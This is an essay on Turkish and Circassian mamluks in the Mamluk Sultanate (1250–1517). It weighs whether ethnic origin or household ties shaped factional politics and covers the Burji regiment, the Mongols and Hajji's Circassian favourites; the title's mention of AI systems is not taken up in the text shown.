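# Turks and Circassians in Mamluk Egypt, and whether AI systems would divide by origin

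## What were the mamluks, and what do the labels Turkish, Circassian, Bahri and Burji mean?

The Mamluk Sultanate ruled Egypt and Syria from 1250 to 1517, with its capital at Cairo. Its army and most of its governing class were mamluks, men whom dealers had brought from abroad as enslaved boys or youths. Their owners converted them to Islam, trained them as cavalrymen and later freed them into military service. Many of the sultans had also begun as mamluks. In the first half of the period most mamluks were Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, chiefly Kipchaks, a nomadic Turkic people. In the second half most were Circassians, from the northwestern Caucasus. Historians divide the two periods at 1382, when Barquq, a Circassian amir (officer), took the throne.

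Muslim rulers had relied on slave soldiers since the ninth century. As Hawting (2005), in *Muslims, Mongols and Crusaders*, recounts, Turks from beyond the Islamic frontier were favourite recruits. They had a name as fighters, and so long as they were not Muslims, raiders and traders could treat them as lawful prey. Al-Salih Ayyub, who ruled Egypt from 1240 to 1249 and belonged to the Ayyubids, the family of Saladin, built up his army with such men, most of them from the Kipchak steppe. He died while Louis IX of France was invading Egypt, and some of the Turkish soldiers soon killed his son and successor. What followed was unusual. The slave soldiers, and others like them, kept the throne for 267 years. Four dates give the outline:

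- 1250: mamluk soldiers kill the Ayyubid sultan of Egypt, and Aybak, one of their amirs, becomes sultan.
- 1279: Qalawun, a Kipchak mamluk, becomes sultan. He and his descendants hold the throne almost without a break for the next century.
- 1382: Barquq deposes the reigning descendant of Qalawun.
- 1517: the Ottomans conquer Egypt.

### From slave to amir

Mamluks began their careers as purchased slaves, and the supply depended on diplomacy. Sultan Baybars (1260–1277) cultivated the rulers of the Golden Horde, the Mongol state that controlled the steppe the slaves came from, and Hawting thinks the slave supply was probably his main reason. Some of the boys were prisoners of war, and others were sold by their families. Yosef's *Ethnic Groups, Social Relationships and Dynasty in the Mamluk Sultanate (1250-1517)* (2012) summarises a doctoral dissertation that built a database of sultans and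 amirs from Arabic chronicles and biographical dictionaries. He finds many captives among the mamluks before about 1310. After that, Turkish mamluks had generally been sold by their families.

In Cairo the buyer, who might be the sultan or an amir, put the boy into barracks, where he learned the basics of Islam and the skills of a mounted soldier. He was then manumitted, or legally freed. Modern accounts usually describe this as automatic at the end of training, at the age of twenty or less. Yosef argues that until the third reign of Qalawun's son al-Nasir Muhammad (1310–1341), many mamluks had to wait for their master's death, and that automatic manumission became the norm only in the later sultanate, under Barquq. If he is right, a mamluk of the early period could spend a good part of his adult life as property, with no legal identity of his own.

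Yosef also rejects the idea that freed mamluks were proud of having been slaves. The word *mamluk* could mean a servant as well as a slave, so an officer who called himself the sultan's mamluk was professing loyalty. Sultans claimed noble blood where they could. The Mongol rulers of Persia taunted Baybars as a slave, and he tried to fabricate a lineage going back to Genghis Khan.

A freed mamluk remained tied to his former owner. Arabic writers distinguished the *ustadh*, the master who had bought and freed a man, from the *makhdum*, the master he served afterwards, though they sometimes mixed the words up. David Ayalon's "Studies on the Structure of the Mamluk Army", reprinted by Hawting, describes this usage and shows how much a man's prospects depended on his *ustadh*. Men bought by the sultan himself had the best prospects. From among them he generally picked the *khassakiyya*, a corps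 of bodyguards and pages who entered his private rooms without asking leave, carried his cups, shoes and pen-boxes, and went abroad as his envoys. Most amirs whose biographies Ayalon read had risen through this corps. Its size varied widely, from forty men under Sultan Qaytbay in 1486, according to a chronicler, to 1,200 by 1516. A few members had never been slaves, including Barquq's father-in-law, the chief engineer of the kingdom, who later became an amir of ten.

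An amir's rank depended on how many horsemen he had to maintain: ten, forty or a hundred. He drew his income from estates whose revenue the sultan assigned to him, and he used part of it to buy mamluks of his own, as the sultan did.

### The household and its rivals

A household consisted of a master, the mamluks he had bought, trained and freed, and his other dependants. The mamluks generally took their group name from the master's name or title, so al-Salih Ayyub's men were the Salihiyya and the amir Yalbugha's were the Yalbughawiyya. Mamluks who had served and been freed by the same master were *khushdashes*. Their bond, *khushdashiyya*, meant they were expected to support one another, even after the master's death.

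Birthplace plays no part in that definition. A Kipchak and a Circassian freed by the same master were khushdashes, while two Kipchaks freed by different masters had no such claim on each other. The household matters so much to any argument about ethnic politics among the mamluks because it gave them a ready basis for taking sides that could cut across origin.

Khushdashiyya could also divide men of one origin. Ayalon thought it healthy as long as discipline held, since it gave each unit pride and some competition with the others. Once discipline slackened, above all in the fifteenth century, it set the units against one another. The mamluks bought by the reigning sultan treated the veterans bought by earlier sultans as inferiors, and some sultans sent the veterans to war while sparing their own men. By then most of the men on both sides were Circassians.

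Historians disagree about how strong the bond was in earlier times. In Ayalon's classic account, a mamluk is loyal to his master and his khushdashes, and an amir's sons do not inherit his rank. Yosef largely accepts this for the period after 1382, but argues that before then, family came first. In his account, mamluks were a substitute for kin and had a special place in the household only where the master had no sons. Sons had a recognised claim to their father's allowances, estates, rank and office (in that order) unless they were still minors when he died. The best thing that could happen to a mamluk was to marry into the sultan's family, because he could then bring his own relatives to Egypt.

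Yosef attributes the later change to circumstance. Circassian mamluks tended to father children late and plague kept returning, so few men left an heir old enough to succeed them, and status passed to their mamluks instead. The explanation is plausible, but the summary omits the counts behind its conclusions, so it is hard to tell how big the shift was.

### How a sultan was made

The sultanate had no settled rule of succession. The leading amirs agreed on a man, or fought until one of them could impose himself, and then swore allegiance to him. The caliph added his sanction, which could make a sultan lawful, but he had no troops with which to impose a choice of his own. Mongol armies had killed the last caliph of Baghdad, the nominal head of Sunni Islam, in 1258, and three years later Baybars installed a surviving member of the Abbasid family as caliph in Cairo. Banister (2014) describes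 how, after elaborate ceremonies, two caliphs in turn delegated to Baybars full authority over the affairs of the Muslims.

According to Levanoni (1994), in *The Mamluk Conception of the Sultanate*, Aybak became sultan in 1250 as a compromise among senior amirs of al-Salih's household, several of whom wanted the throne for themselves. They chose him because he was weak and they expected to remove him without much trouble. Instead, Aybak had the most dangerous of them killed within a few years, and many of the dead man's comrades fled to Syria. *The Source of Power in the Formation Years of the Mamluk State* argues from cases like this that historians who rest a sultan's power on both his own household and his fellow amirs overlook how often the two were in conflict.

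In another pattern, the amirs enthroned a dead sultan's son, often a boy, while the strongest of them competed for real control. The winner then sent the boy into retirement and took the title himself. Historians have long argued over whether such sons had a right to the throne or only held it until an amir took over. Levanoni reports that Ayalon thought the principle of heredity was weak at first and that the Circassians dropped it altogether, but that he also found no mention anywhere in the period of a rule against a hereditary sultanate. Levanoni describes the mamluks' attitude as somewhat ambiguous, which seems about right, since they habitually deposed sultans' sons but had no doctrine against their succession.

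### The Qalawunids

For about a century, the throne mostly stayed in Qalawun's family. Qalawun had been one of al-Salih's Kipchak mamluks, but his children were not mamluks, because they were freeborn Muslims who had never been bought, trained in barracks or freed. His son al-Nasir Muhammad reigned three times, the last for thirty-one years. Three amirs from outside the family held the throne briefly at intervals between 1294 and 1310.

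After al-Nasir Muhammad died in 1341, Qusun, one of his most powerful agents, gained so much control over Egypt and Syria that he seemed certain to become sultan (Van Steenbergen 2015). His bid failed, and in Van Steenbergen's account this failure started the practice of dynastic succession that followed. Over the next four decades, a dozen of al-Nasir Muhammad's sons, grandsons and great-grandsons held the throne while amirs fought over who would govern in their name.

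Modern historians often treat the Qalawunids' hereditary rule as an exception to the mamluk way of ruling. Yosef objects that the Qalawunids lasted longer than the Ayyubids, whom everybody calls a dynasty, and that the Arabic sources explicitly refer to a "state of the house of Qalawun". He would rather ask why no family managed the same after 1382. Either way, Barquq pushed aside a royal line that year, and its last members had never served in any regiment.

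### Four labels

The usual textbook names for the two halves of the sultanate, Bahri and Burji, come from two regiments. *Bahr* means a sea or a great river, in Egypt the Nile, and al-Salih Ayyub quartered the Bahriyya regiment on the island of Rawda, in the river opposite Cairo. *Burj* means a tower, and Qalawun founded the Burjiyya regiment and lodged it in the towers of Cairo's citadel. Its members came largely from the Caucasus, and the fifteenth-century historian al-Maqrizi, whom Ayalon cites, names the Circassians among the peoples they came from. Later writers used Bahri for the years 1250 to 1382 and Burji for 1382 to 1517.

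"Bahri" fits the beginning of its period fairly well, since Baybars and Qalawun both came from that regiment. It fits the fourteenth-century Qalawunid princes badly, for the reason just given.

"Burji" is worse, because it has encouraged a common story that the Burji regiment grew strong in its towers and overthrew the Bahris in 1382. The regiment was about a century old by then, and had already put its own sultan on the throne in 1309, though he lasted less than a year. Barquq, who took the throne in 1382, came from a different group, the Yalbughawiyya. This was the household of Yalbugha, who had been a dominant amir under one of al-Nasir Muhammad's sons, and Levanoni notes that it dominated factional politics in the 1370s and 1380s. The confusion probably arose because Barquq and most of the Burjiyya were Circassian.

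Ayalon (1990), in the subtitle of *Baḥrī Mamlūks, Burjī Mamlūks*, calls the names Bahri and Burji inadequate for the two reigns of the sultanate. People who lived under it wrote instead of *dawlat al-atrak*, the state (or rule) of the Turks, and *dawlat al-jarakisa*, the state of the Circassians. "Mamluk Sultanate" is also largely a modern term. Yosef finds an Arabic equivalent, *dawlat al-mamalik*, only after 1382, and rarely then.

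Yosef concludes that contemporaries saw their rulers as an ethnic group first. He points out that naming a state after the people who ruled it was common in the Islamic world (the Ayyubid state was also the state of the Kurds), and that when Kitbugha, a Mongol war captive, became sultan in the 1290s, writers called his reign the "Mongol state". The second case is good evidence, because a single reign got its own ethnic label from one man's origin.

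The Belgian historian Jo Van Steenbergen draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same vocabulary. His *Nomen est omen* rereads Ayalon's article, which found that the sources used "Rule of the Turks" almost generically for the whole polity. In Van Steenbergen's view, the phrase described a political elite defined in socially constructed and inclusive terms, so neither "mamluk" nor a plain ethnic term can replace it. A fact that Yosef reports supports this view. The sons of Baybars and Qalawun who became sultans had Mongol mothers, so al-Nasir Muhammad, the most celebrated ruler of the "state of the Turks", was half Mongol as well as freeborn. Since the label readily covered him, it can't have been a strict test of descent.

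The two readings conflict less than they seem to. A name can begin with the origin of the men in power and then spread to everyone attached to them. Such a name would be a poor guide to any individual's ancestry but would still show what contemporaries thought worth naming. "Turkish period" and "Circassian period" are better labels than "Bahri" and "Burji", as long as they are taken to mean where most of the mamluks came from. They don't establish that Turks and Circassians took opposite sides in 1382. To judge that, one needs to know how a mamluk's origin affected his position within the ranks.

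## How did a mamluk's ethnic origin show, and what did it change for him?

The bond among khushdashes ignored birthplace, but it settled only whom a man owed support. It seems to fit the view, long held by historians, that origin stopped mattering once a boy entered the barracks. The outline of *Turkic and Circassian between Ethnonym and Socionym*, a Belgian research project, describes the common belief that mamluks shed their people and language and became only mamluks. Yosef has done the most systematic work on how origin affected the way masters and biographers treated a mamluk.

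For the sultans and amirs in his database, Yosef recorded what Arabic writers reported of each man's origin, appearance, cultural habits and social ties, along with the stereotyped qualities they attached to him. He also worked out which names were given to mamluks of which people, since mamluks bore names that others had chosen for them. This helps him trace their origins, date changes in the make-up of the army more closely, and look for cases of what Arabic calls *jinsiyya*, solidarity among men of the same ethnic origin. The full argument about names is in his sixty-page chapter *The Names of the Mamlūks* (2022).

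He concludes that origin was an extremely important part of a mamluk's identity and that Mamluk society divided along ethnic lines. In his account, a man's origin determined his name, dress, looks and the offices open to him, and each ethnic group had a strong sense of solidarity.

A mamluk didn't choose his own name as a boy, so it is good evidence of how the people who handled him had classified him. That makes names useful for studying how mamluks were treated, but they are weaker evidence of how the men saw themselves. The argument also risks being circular, because if origin is sometimes inferred from the name, those cases can't also show that names followed origin.

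Yosef's clearest example of looks affecting office is the Mongols, whom sultans made arms-bearers and mace-bearers because they were tall. These men surrounded the sultan at ceremonies and were meant to inspire awe. Yosef also writes that contemporaries thought only men of the ruling group's origin were fit for the most senior posts, above all the sultanate. That can't have been more than a strong preference, because the Mongol Kitbugha took the throne in the middle of the Turkish period, and the writers who resented his origin still had to record him as sultan.

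### Turks and non-Turks

In the thirteenth century hardly any mamluk had a family within reach. *Mamluks and Their Relatives in the Period of the Mamluk Sultanate (1250–1517)* (Yosef 2012) finds no relatives who came to join mamluk sultans or amirs in those early decades. Yosef assumes that the Mongol invasion had uprooted the families of most Kipchaks, and that enslavement cut the boys off completely. Turks began to differ from other mamluks in this respect early in the fourteenth century, when Turkish families on the steppe became the usual sellers of Turkish boys, because a boy whose parents had sold him could hope to find them again.

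Yosef then argues that non-Turkish mamluks fell behind at each stage of life. By non-Turkish he means chiefly Circassians, Armenians and Rumis (people from Byzantine or formerly Byzantine lands). He is surer of some steps than of others:

1. Non-Turks generally came as prisoners of war. The working paper on his dissertation states this flatly, but the article on relatives has "we may assume".
2. Most had been Christians, and contemporaries held it against them even after conversion. He states this without reservation.
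3. Their masters freed them later than they freed Turks. This is "probably" so, or "it seems".
4. They started families later. He says there is evidence of this from before 1382. That late freedom was the cause is again "probably".
5. They had almost no chance of marrying into the Qalawunid family, and so of bringing their own relatives to Egypt. He states this as a finding.

The evidence for the first step is thin. It comes from one well-placed witness, al-Umari, an official and encyclopaedist who died in 1349, and he describes only one reign. He says that the Circassians were war captives, while the Turks had been sold by their families. Yosef admits in a footnote that he can't corroborate this, because biographies of Circassian mamluks from the Turkish period usually don't mention how they arrived. For the same reason, the lack of any record of Circassian parents selling a son is only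 weak evidence that none did.

There is plenty of testimony on the second step, nearly all of it hostile. Writers linked these men's fair looks to their Christian past and to bad character, and called them false Muslims, disloyal, cruel, stupid and even ugly. Few non-Turks learned Arabic, which added to the hostility, and their patronage of foreign scholars of the Hanafi school of law turned local scholars of the rival Shafi'i school against them. Scholars also wrote the biographies, so some of the abuse may reflect a quarrel over patronage. It is better evidence of prejudice among the educated than of what masters did with the Circassian boys they bought.

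According to Yosef, nearly all the Turkish and Mongol mamluks who became sultan in the Turkish period started families in their thirties, usually at about 35, though Aybak was 40 or even 45. The Circassian sultans started theirs in their forties or later, usually after 45, except al-Mu'ayyad Shaykh, who was about 35. Data on a few dozen amirs show a similar difference. Before 1382 they rarely had children before the age of 30, and afterwards rarely before 35.

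These figures compare two periods, but a claim of unequal treatment needs a comparison of Turks and Circassians under the same sultan. The proposed cause, late manumission, also fits the Circassian sultans badly. Barquq bought two of them, Jaqmaq and Inal, and by Yosef's own account automatic manumission had become the norm during Barquq's reign. If they fathered children late, a long wait for freedom is unlikely to have been the reason. Yosef answers that discrimination in the earlier period had already taught Circassians to put less weight on having a family, and that they also brought a custom of treating children and slaves alike. That could be right, but it is much harder to check than a date of manumission.

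The fifth step has the best evidence. Yosef lists ten mamluk amirs of the Turkish period whose relatives came to join them. All ten were Turks or Mongols who married into the Qalawunid family. Of the eight whose age at marriage he can estimate, seven were 30 or younger, including two under 18. The relatives became amirs on arrival. One of the ten was Qusun, who nearly became sultan in 1341. He was an adult when he was formally sold to al-Nasir Muhammad, and he took pride in not being a real slave and in having skipped the usual training.

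The list has only ten names, though, and Turks were the majority. If one mamluk in ten had been non-Turkish, ten favourites picked without regard to origin would include no outsider about a third of the time. If one in five had been, this would happen about a tenth of the time. The list is consistent with exclusion but doesn't prove it. Exclusion is the likelier explanation because it matches the contempt in the biographies, and because the sultan personally controlled these marriages and the permission to bring in kin.

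Yosef thinks the effects went well beyond marriage. In his view, a mamluk fully lost the mark of slavery only when he had a family, so contemporaries saw non-Turks as "more enslaved" than Turks. Men without kin put more into their ties with their master and their khushdashes, and they developed what he calls a slave ethos. If so, origin and household were never quite separate, because exclusion by origin would have made the household matter more to a Circassian than to a favoured Turk. Yosef twice introduces the slave ethos with "it seems" and once states it as fact, but the surviving biographies probably can't settle the matter.

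### The Mongols: a line that formed and dissolved

Mongols had a different history, which shows how much an ethnic division could depend on events outside Egypt. From the reign of Baybars onwards, quarrels inside the Ilkhanate, the Mongol state in Persia, drove refugees into the sultanate, where they were known as *wafidiyya*, immigrants who had never been slaves. The sultanate also took prisoners in its wars with the Ilkhans, and many of these became mamluks. Qalawun owned large numbers of them, and until 1310 Mongol mamluks were a significant part of the elite. One of them, Salar, was captured in the 1270s and rose so high that his daughter married a grandson of Qalawun. His relatives reached Egypt in about 1305.

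Mongol birth carried prestige, and almost every sultan up to al-Nasir Muhammad had a Mongol wife. But the Ilkhans were still the enemy and, for most of this time, not Muslims, and mistrust of them spread to the Mongols in Cairo. People accused these refugees and captives of conspiring against Kipchak sultans, working for the Ilkhans and trying to escape to them. Writers called them false Muslims, although almost all had converted, and described them as cruel, crude and frivolous. They also tied the Mongols' darker skin to wickedness. Mongols had different names from Kipchaks and tended not to know Arabic. Yosef (2024), in *The Term Turkī Khāliṣ in Mamluk Sources*, suggests that few learned Arabic because they first had to learn Kipchak Turkish, the soldiers' common language.

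Chroniclers report quite a few episodes in which Mongols acted together out of jinsiyya. In the best known, critics of Kitbugha said that he promoted the Oirats, a Mongol people who had arrived as refugees, and called the Oirats traitors who weren't true Muslims. They also explicitly linked the disasters of his reign to his Mongol origin. Their hostility makes it difficult to judge how far he really favoured the Oirats. The accusation shows that contemporaries expected a sultan to favour men of his own origin, and that they found this scandalous when they disapproved of that origin.

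In 1310 al-Nasir Muhammad, whose own mother was Mongol, took the throne for the third time, and the chronicles then report large purges aimed at Mongols. The division between Mongols and Turks disappeared over the next fifteen years or so. The Ilkhans had become Muslims, and in 1323 the two states settled their conflict. Prisoners and refugees stopped coming. Al-Nasir Muhammad divorced his Mongol wife and made marriage alliances with the families of his own amirs. He bought many mamluks from the Golden Horde, where Mongols and Kipchaks had by now intermarried. Contemporary writers have him declare that, with the war over, Mongols and Turks were *jins wahid*, "one race" (Yosef later translates it as "one people"). From the 1320s these writers called newly arrived mamluks Turks and no longer used "Mongol" or "Tatar" for them.

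Yosef's working paper attributes this quick change mainly to the peace, which removed the reason to suspect a Mongol in the ranks. The 2024 article gives more weight to the mixing of peoples on the steppe, which made the old distinction hard to draw. Both probably played a part, but the purges matter too, since some of the Mongols under suspicion did not live to see their reputation restored. Their successors had been sold by their own families and came from a friendly country, so "Mongol" no longer described a group with a grievance or a foreign patron.

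The change was not permanent. Mamluks whom the chroniclers called "Tatar" appear again from the 1360s, and most of those the historian Ibn Taghribirdi calls Tatar had arrived in the late fourteenth century. Yosef links them to the westward campaigns of the conqueror Timur (Tamerlane). He first wrote, in the working paper, that nobody thought badly of them by then, because the Ilkhans were gone and the growing number of Circassians had become the greater evil. But in 2024 he noted that many of them had the same bad reputation as the earlier Mongols, including the stock charge of naivety.

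A few mamluks still felt strongly about their origin. Baybugha al-Muzaffari, a mamluk of Barquq's, revered Genghis Khan and wanted to kill a Circassian amir who had spoken disrespectfully of Genghis. Sultan Barsbay, himself a Circassian, used to provoke Baybugha by sending a Circassian to insult the Tatars in front of him. Earlier, in 1414, Baybugha was arrested with two other amirs, and Ibn Taghribirdi remarks that all three were of Tatar stock. That looks like a faction, though three men are too few to rule out coincidence. The Tatars were already a small group in 1396, when two of Timur's men, prisoners in Cairo, wrote a letter in Mongol for Barquq. None of the sultan's companions could read it, and he had to send for a mamluk who knew a little Mongol.

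Their label then changed again. Ibn Taghribirdi calls these men Tatars when he narrates events of the 1410s and 1420s, but he calls the same men Turks in their obituaries. Yosef argues that by the 1430s or 1440s "Tatar" had come to mean a man from the Golden Horde, so historians needed another word for Mongols and Central Asians, and some settled on "pure Turk". This argument rests on a handful of passages, but the broader point that the label depended on who was writing is well supported. From the middle of the fourteenth century, Europeans mostly called slaves from the Golden Horde Tatars, while writers in Egypt generally called them Turks. In the sultanate, "Tatar" was for a long time the name of an enemy.

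### How Circassian were the Circassians?

"Circassian", like "Turk", which could include Mongols, may have been a loose label. Robert Irwin raises the question in the title of his chapter "How Circassian Were the Circassian Mamluks?" (in Amitai and Conermann 2019). Solak asks almost the same question in Turkish in *Çerkez Memlûkler Çerkez mi?* and answers that the mamluks of the later period came from various peoples of the Caucasus. He argues that calling them all Circassian was a generalisation that has given the whole period a misleading name.

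"Circassian" was a name used by outsiders. The people it most properly describes, in the northwestern Caucasus, call themselves Adyghe. Medieval Europeans also knew them as Zikhs, and Giorgio Interiano, a Genoese traveller of the late fifteenth century, used both foreign names in the title of his description, *The Life and Country of the Zikhs, Called Circassians. A Remarkable Account*. The Caucasus has many languages, several of them unrelated to one another, so two boys whom a Cairo clerk recorded as Circassian may not have understood each other when they arrived.

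Mamluks could soon share Turkish. Kipchak Turkish was the common language of the army, and Turkish kept its standing at court under Circassian rulers. Sultan al-Ghawri (1501–1516) had come to Egypt as a Circassian slave, and his court commissioned the first verse translation of the Persian *Book of Kings* into Ottoman Turkish. One of the books recording his learned evening gatherings mixes Turkish and Persian into its Arabic. Language would therefore have been a poor basis for a Circassian party, since it did not set Circassians apart from Turks very sharply and did not necessarily unite them with each other.

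The label still had meaning. Mauder (2024), in *The Quraysh of the Circassians*, starts from the view that people create ethnic identities by labelling themselves and others, and that these identities have effects when those involved accept them as true. He finds that men at al-Ghawri's court told three different stories about where the Circassians came from, all of which gave them a place in Islamic history. These men also ranked Circassian lineages. Earlier, in the fifteenth century, the historian al-Ayni had traced the ancestors of one Circassian sultan to the Arab tribe of Ghassan. Whether or not these genealogies were true, the people who told them thought being Circassian worth explaining.

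This evidence comes mostly from a time when Circassians already ruled. It is less clear that Circassians formed a distinct group in the decades before 1382. The disadvantages Yosef describes also affected Armenians and Rumis, and he often treats "non-Turkish" mamluks as one group. A Circassian in the barracks of the 1340s was an outsider mainly because he was not a Turk and had probably been born a Christian. He shared that position with men from quite different countries, some of whom would have been his khushdashes.

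## What did Circassian groups win and lose before 1382?

Circassians twice came close to controlling the sultanate before Barquq did. Qalawun's Burji regiment, many of whose men were Circassian, joined the struggles after his death in 1290, and its leader, Baybars al-Jashnakir, became sultan in 1309 and ruled for less than a year. In 1346 and 1347 Sultan Hajji, a grandson of Qalawun, favoured Circassians at court. The leading amirs banished them soon after his death.

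Ayalon's *The Circassians In The Mamlūk Kingdom* (1949) is the classic account of the Circassians as a group with its own political history. It links their rule with the army's decline and treats earlier lapses of discipline as sporadic. Levanoni's *A Turning Point in Mamluk History* (1995) argues instead that the decline began with al-Nasir Muhammad, who from 1310 spoiled his mamluks with money and quick promotion. This dispute also affects how we read the earlier episodes, in which Circassians might have held together because of their shared origin or because they had the same master. If mamluks were already selling their loyalty in the 1340s, as Levanoni claims, neither bond may have been strong by then.

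### The men in the towers

Amitai (2008) quotes a report that Qalawun purchased 12,000 "Turkish, Mongol, and other Mamluks", which doesn't name the Circassians although he bought many of them. Some modern estimates of his troops start at about 7,000. Al-Maqrizi says that he set apart 3,700 men for the towers, which would make the Burji regiment about three-tenths to just over half of his mamluks.

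Al-Maqrizi died in 1442, a century and a half after Qalawun. Levanoni checked later descriptions of the early mamluk system against writers of Qalawun's own time and found that they agreed. That is a good reason to trust al-Maqrizi on how the barracks worked, but it doesn't confirm the numbers he gives.

Al-Maqrizi places As in the towers along with the Circassians. The As were Alans, a people of the Caucasus who spoke an Iranian language unrelated to Circassian. He also reports that Qalawun lodged his Kipchaks in another part of the citadel and gave them posts closer to his person. If so, the sultan sorted his household by origin, and the Burjis shared quarters, duties and prospects because he had grouped them together. At first they hardly left the citadel, but Qalawun's son Khalil later let them go into the city by day if they came back at night. Men who lived like this for years could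 have acted as a group whether or not they felt any attachment to the Caucasus.

The sources reveal less about why Qalawun wanted Circassians. In al-Maqrizi's account, he boasts that other kings left money or buildings, whereas he had made fortresses to protect himself, his children and the Muslims. By fortresses he meant all his mamluks, so the boast doesn't explain why he chose Circassians. Historians often suppose that he wanted a counterweight to the Kipchak amirs, some of whom had been his equals before he took the throne. This is plausible, since a sultan had most to fear from his old comrades, but it is inferred from what he did. Egymonuments' *Circassian Mamluks (Burji)*, a page on an Egyptian government website, describes the regiment as loyal to Qalawun and his descendants. Its later record was mixed, since in 1309 it supported the man who replaced his son.

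### From Khalil's murder to Baybars al-Jashnakir

Nearly all the contenders of the next twenty years had the same master, so a common master does little to explain who fought whom. Mazor's *The Rise and Fall of a Muslim Regiment* (2015) traces how Qalawun's mamluks, the Mansuriyya, ruled in name or in fact from 1290 to 1310. Kitbugha, his successor Lajin, and Baybars al-Jashnakir were all Mansuris and therefore khushdashes, yet they spent much of the period deposing one another. The Burji regiment was a smaller group inside the same household.

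In December 1293 several amirs murdered Khalil. One of them, Baydara, claimed the throne but died within a day or so. The amirs then enthroned Khalil's young brother al-Nasir Muhammad, while Kitbugha and the vizier, Sanjar al-Shuja'i, competed for control. Early in 1294 al-Shuja'i tried to remove Kitbugha. He held the citadel, and the Burjis inside it fought for him in return for a lot of money. Kitbugha besieged them with a force that included many Mongols and Kurds, and al-Shuja'i died. Kitbugha then moved Burjis out of the towers and scattered them among other quarters.

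Al-Shuja'i was not known as a Circassian, so this was not simply a fight between Circassians and Mongols, although the chroniclers did notice Kitbugha's following among his own people. Al-Shuja'i was one of Qalawun's mamluks who happened to hold the building where the regiment lived, and he paid its men. Kitbugha responded by breaking up the regiment's lodgings, which suggests he thought the danger came from several thousand armed men living together above Cairo.

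The Burji regiment recovered. Kitbugha took the throne for himself at the end of 1294, and Lajin drove him from it two years later. In January 1299 Kurji, who commanded the Burjis, killed Lajin in the citadel. He and his chief partner, Tughji, mainly resented Lajin's deputy, who had been pushing established amirs out of their posts. They planned to make Tughji sultan and Kurji his viceroy, although Tughji was one of Khalil's former mamluks and so came from another household. Both men were dead within days. Kurji's name looks like the Arabic word for "Georgian", so the head of the supposedly Circassian regiment may have come from a different Caucasian people.

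The amirs brought back al-Nasir Muhammad, now in his early teens, and two men ruled for him. Salar, a Mongol, was viceroy, and Baybars al-Jashnakir ("the sultan's food taster") ran the royal household. Ibn Taghribirdi describes the Burjis as Baybars's party, while Salar relied on other mamluks from the older regiments. Under this arrangement the Burjis won more than ever before. Their amirs gained estates and influence, and people who wanted something from the government went to them for help.

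In 1309 al-Nasir Muhammad, tired of living on an allowance, left Cairo on the pretext of a pilgrimage, stopped at the fortress of Karak in what is now Jordan, and gave up the throne. The amirs offered the throne to Salar, who declined and proposed Baybars, and the Burjis loudly agreed. The chroniclers suggest that Salar was afraid of the Burjis.

So the regiment's support mattered, but it wasn't enough alone. Levanoni compares the seven amirs who took power between 1250 and 1310 and finds that six of them, including Baybars, followed much the same path. Each already ran the state through a high office, controlled the treasury and part of the army, and became sultan when most of the army's factions pledged their loyalty. The six also included Aybak and Qalawun, who were Turks, and Kitbugha, who was a Mongol. If Baybars's accession had been a Circassian seizure of power, one would expect his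 route to differ from theirs.

Baybars's fall is more informative because it forced men to choose sides. From Karak, al-Nasir Muhammad won over the governors of Aleppo and Hama, both former mamluks of his father, Qalawun. Baybars sent troops to stop him, but their commander, Baybars's son-in-law Burulghi, deserted to al-Nasir Muhammad. Of the main governors in Syria, Aqqush al-Afram of Damascus held out for Baybars the longest. Biographers describe al-Afram as a Circassian, and he is the best case for Circassian solidarity in these years. But he had also been one of Qalawun's mamluks and was an old friend of Baybars, which would explain his loyalty nearly as well. Still, other khushdashes of Baybars, who were not Circassian, abandoned him sooner.

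Baybars gave up the throne early in 1310, and al-Nasir Muhammad had him strangled that spring. Baybars may not have been a Circassian. Modern accounts usually say he was, since he led the Burjis. Ibn Taghribirdi, himself the son of a mamluk, was unsure but thought Baybars was more likely a Turk, which would make Barquq the first Circassian sultan rather than the second. Ibn Taghribirdi wrote under Circassian sultans, so he had no obvious reason to deny that Baybars was one. If he was right, the Burjis' one sultan was a Turk whom they followed for his rank and patronage.

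Al-Nasir Muhammad then purged Baybars's Burjis as well as the Mongols. Other mamluks of Qalawun did better. Mazor (2014) finds that the Mansuriyya, as Qalawun's mamluks were called, were prominent throughout al-Nasir Muhammad's third reign, and reports several explanations. Amitai, for instance, thinks that the sultan promoted amirs from outside his own household to balance his own mamluks. So a man could survive having belonged to Qalawun, but the Burjis may have suffered for backing the usurper Baybars rather than for being Circassian. A list of Circassian Mansuris who had opposed Baybars, with what became of them after 1310, would help show whether origin mattered.

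For the years from 1293 to 1310, the chroniclers mostly write about the Burjiyya, a regiment, and seldom about the Circassians as a party. The regiment did not return to power, although Levanoni notes that historians of the Mamluk era thought of the later Circassian sultans as its heirs.

### Hajji's Circassians

In the next episode, thirty-six years later, the chroniclers do say "Circassians". Hajji became sultan in September 1346, after the amirs had overthrown his brother. Unlike the child sultans of the period, he meant to rule. But the great amirs and most of the royal troops were his father's men, so he needed followers who owed their position to him.

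Hajji's agent was an officer named Ghurlu, or Aghizlu. According to Ibn Taghribirdi, Hajji used Ghurlu to gather Circassian mamluks from every quarter and draw them close to him, and meant to raise them above the Turks. They became conspicuous at court for their large headgear, which other soldiers took as a sign of their growing confidence. According to the encyclopaedia article *Al-Muzaffar Hajji*, Ghurlu also tried to curb three of the leading amirs, among them the viceroy, Arutay, and they conspired against him. Ghurlu was dead before the end of the reign. Hajji had meanwhile alienated nearly everyone else with executions, and in December 1347 the amirs defeated and killed him. They put his young brother Hasan on the throne, then rounded up and exiled the Circassians, calling them greedy and quarrelsome.

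Origin plainly guided the choice of men in 1347. Ghurlu gathered Circassians from different places, so they can't all have been khushdashes, and the amirs singled out the same men for banishment as Circassians. The Burjis of 1309 had already been a regiment, whereas these favourites became a group only because Ghurlu was looking for Circassians.

It is harder to say whether the Circassians acted out of jinsiyya. Historians generally take Ghurlu to have been a Circassian. His other byname, al-Sayfi, is the kind that mamluks of amirs had, so he probably had not grown up in the royal barracks with the men he promoted, and shared origin would naturally explain his interest in them. But if historians believe he was Circassian because of the company he kept, his origin can't also explain that company. The chroniclers also tell us more about what Hajji, Ghurlu and the amirs did with these Circassians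 than about what the Circassians did together. They don't appear to have mounted a serious defence of either patron.

Van Steenbergen's *Order out of Chaos* (2006) describes politics between 1341 and 1382 as a system of exchange. A patron secured ranks, estates and protection for his clients, who served him and accepted his orders in return. Most of them left once he had nothing more to give, but a small core often stayed, and Van Steenbergen finds that it frequently included relatives. When Yalbugha al-Yahyawi, the governor of Damascus, rebelled against Hajji in 1347 and failed, only a handful of amirs fled with him, along with his father, two sons and other kin. Van Steenbergen gives ethnicity only a few pages, as one more tie that a patron might use. On this reading, Hajji's Circassians were clients who lost their patron, and the question is who would have stood by them without gaining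 from it.

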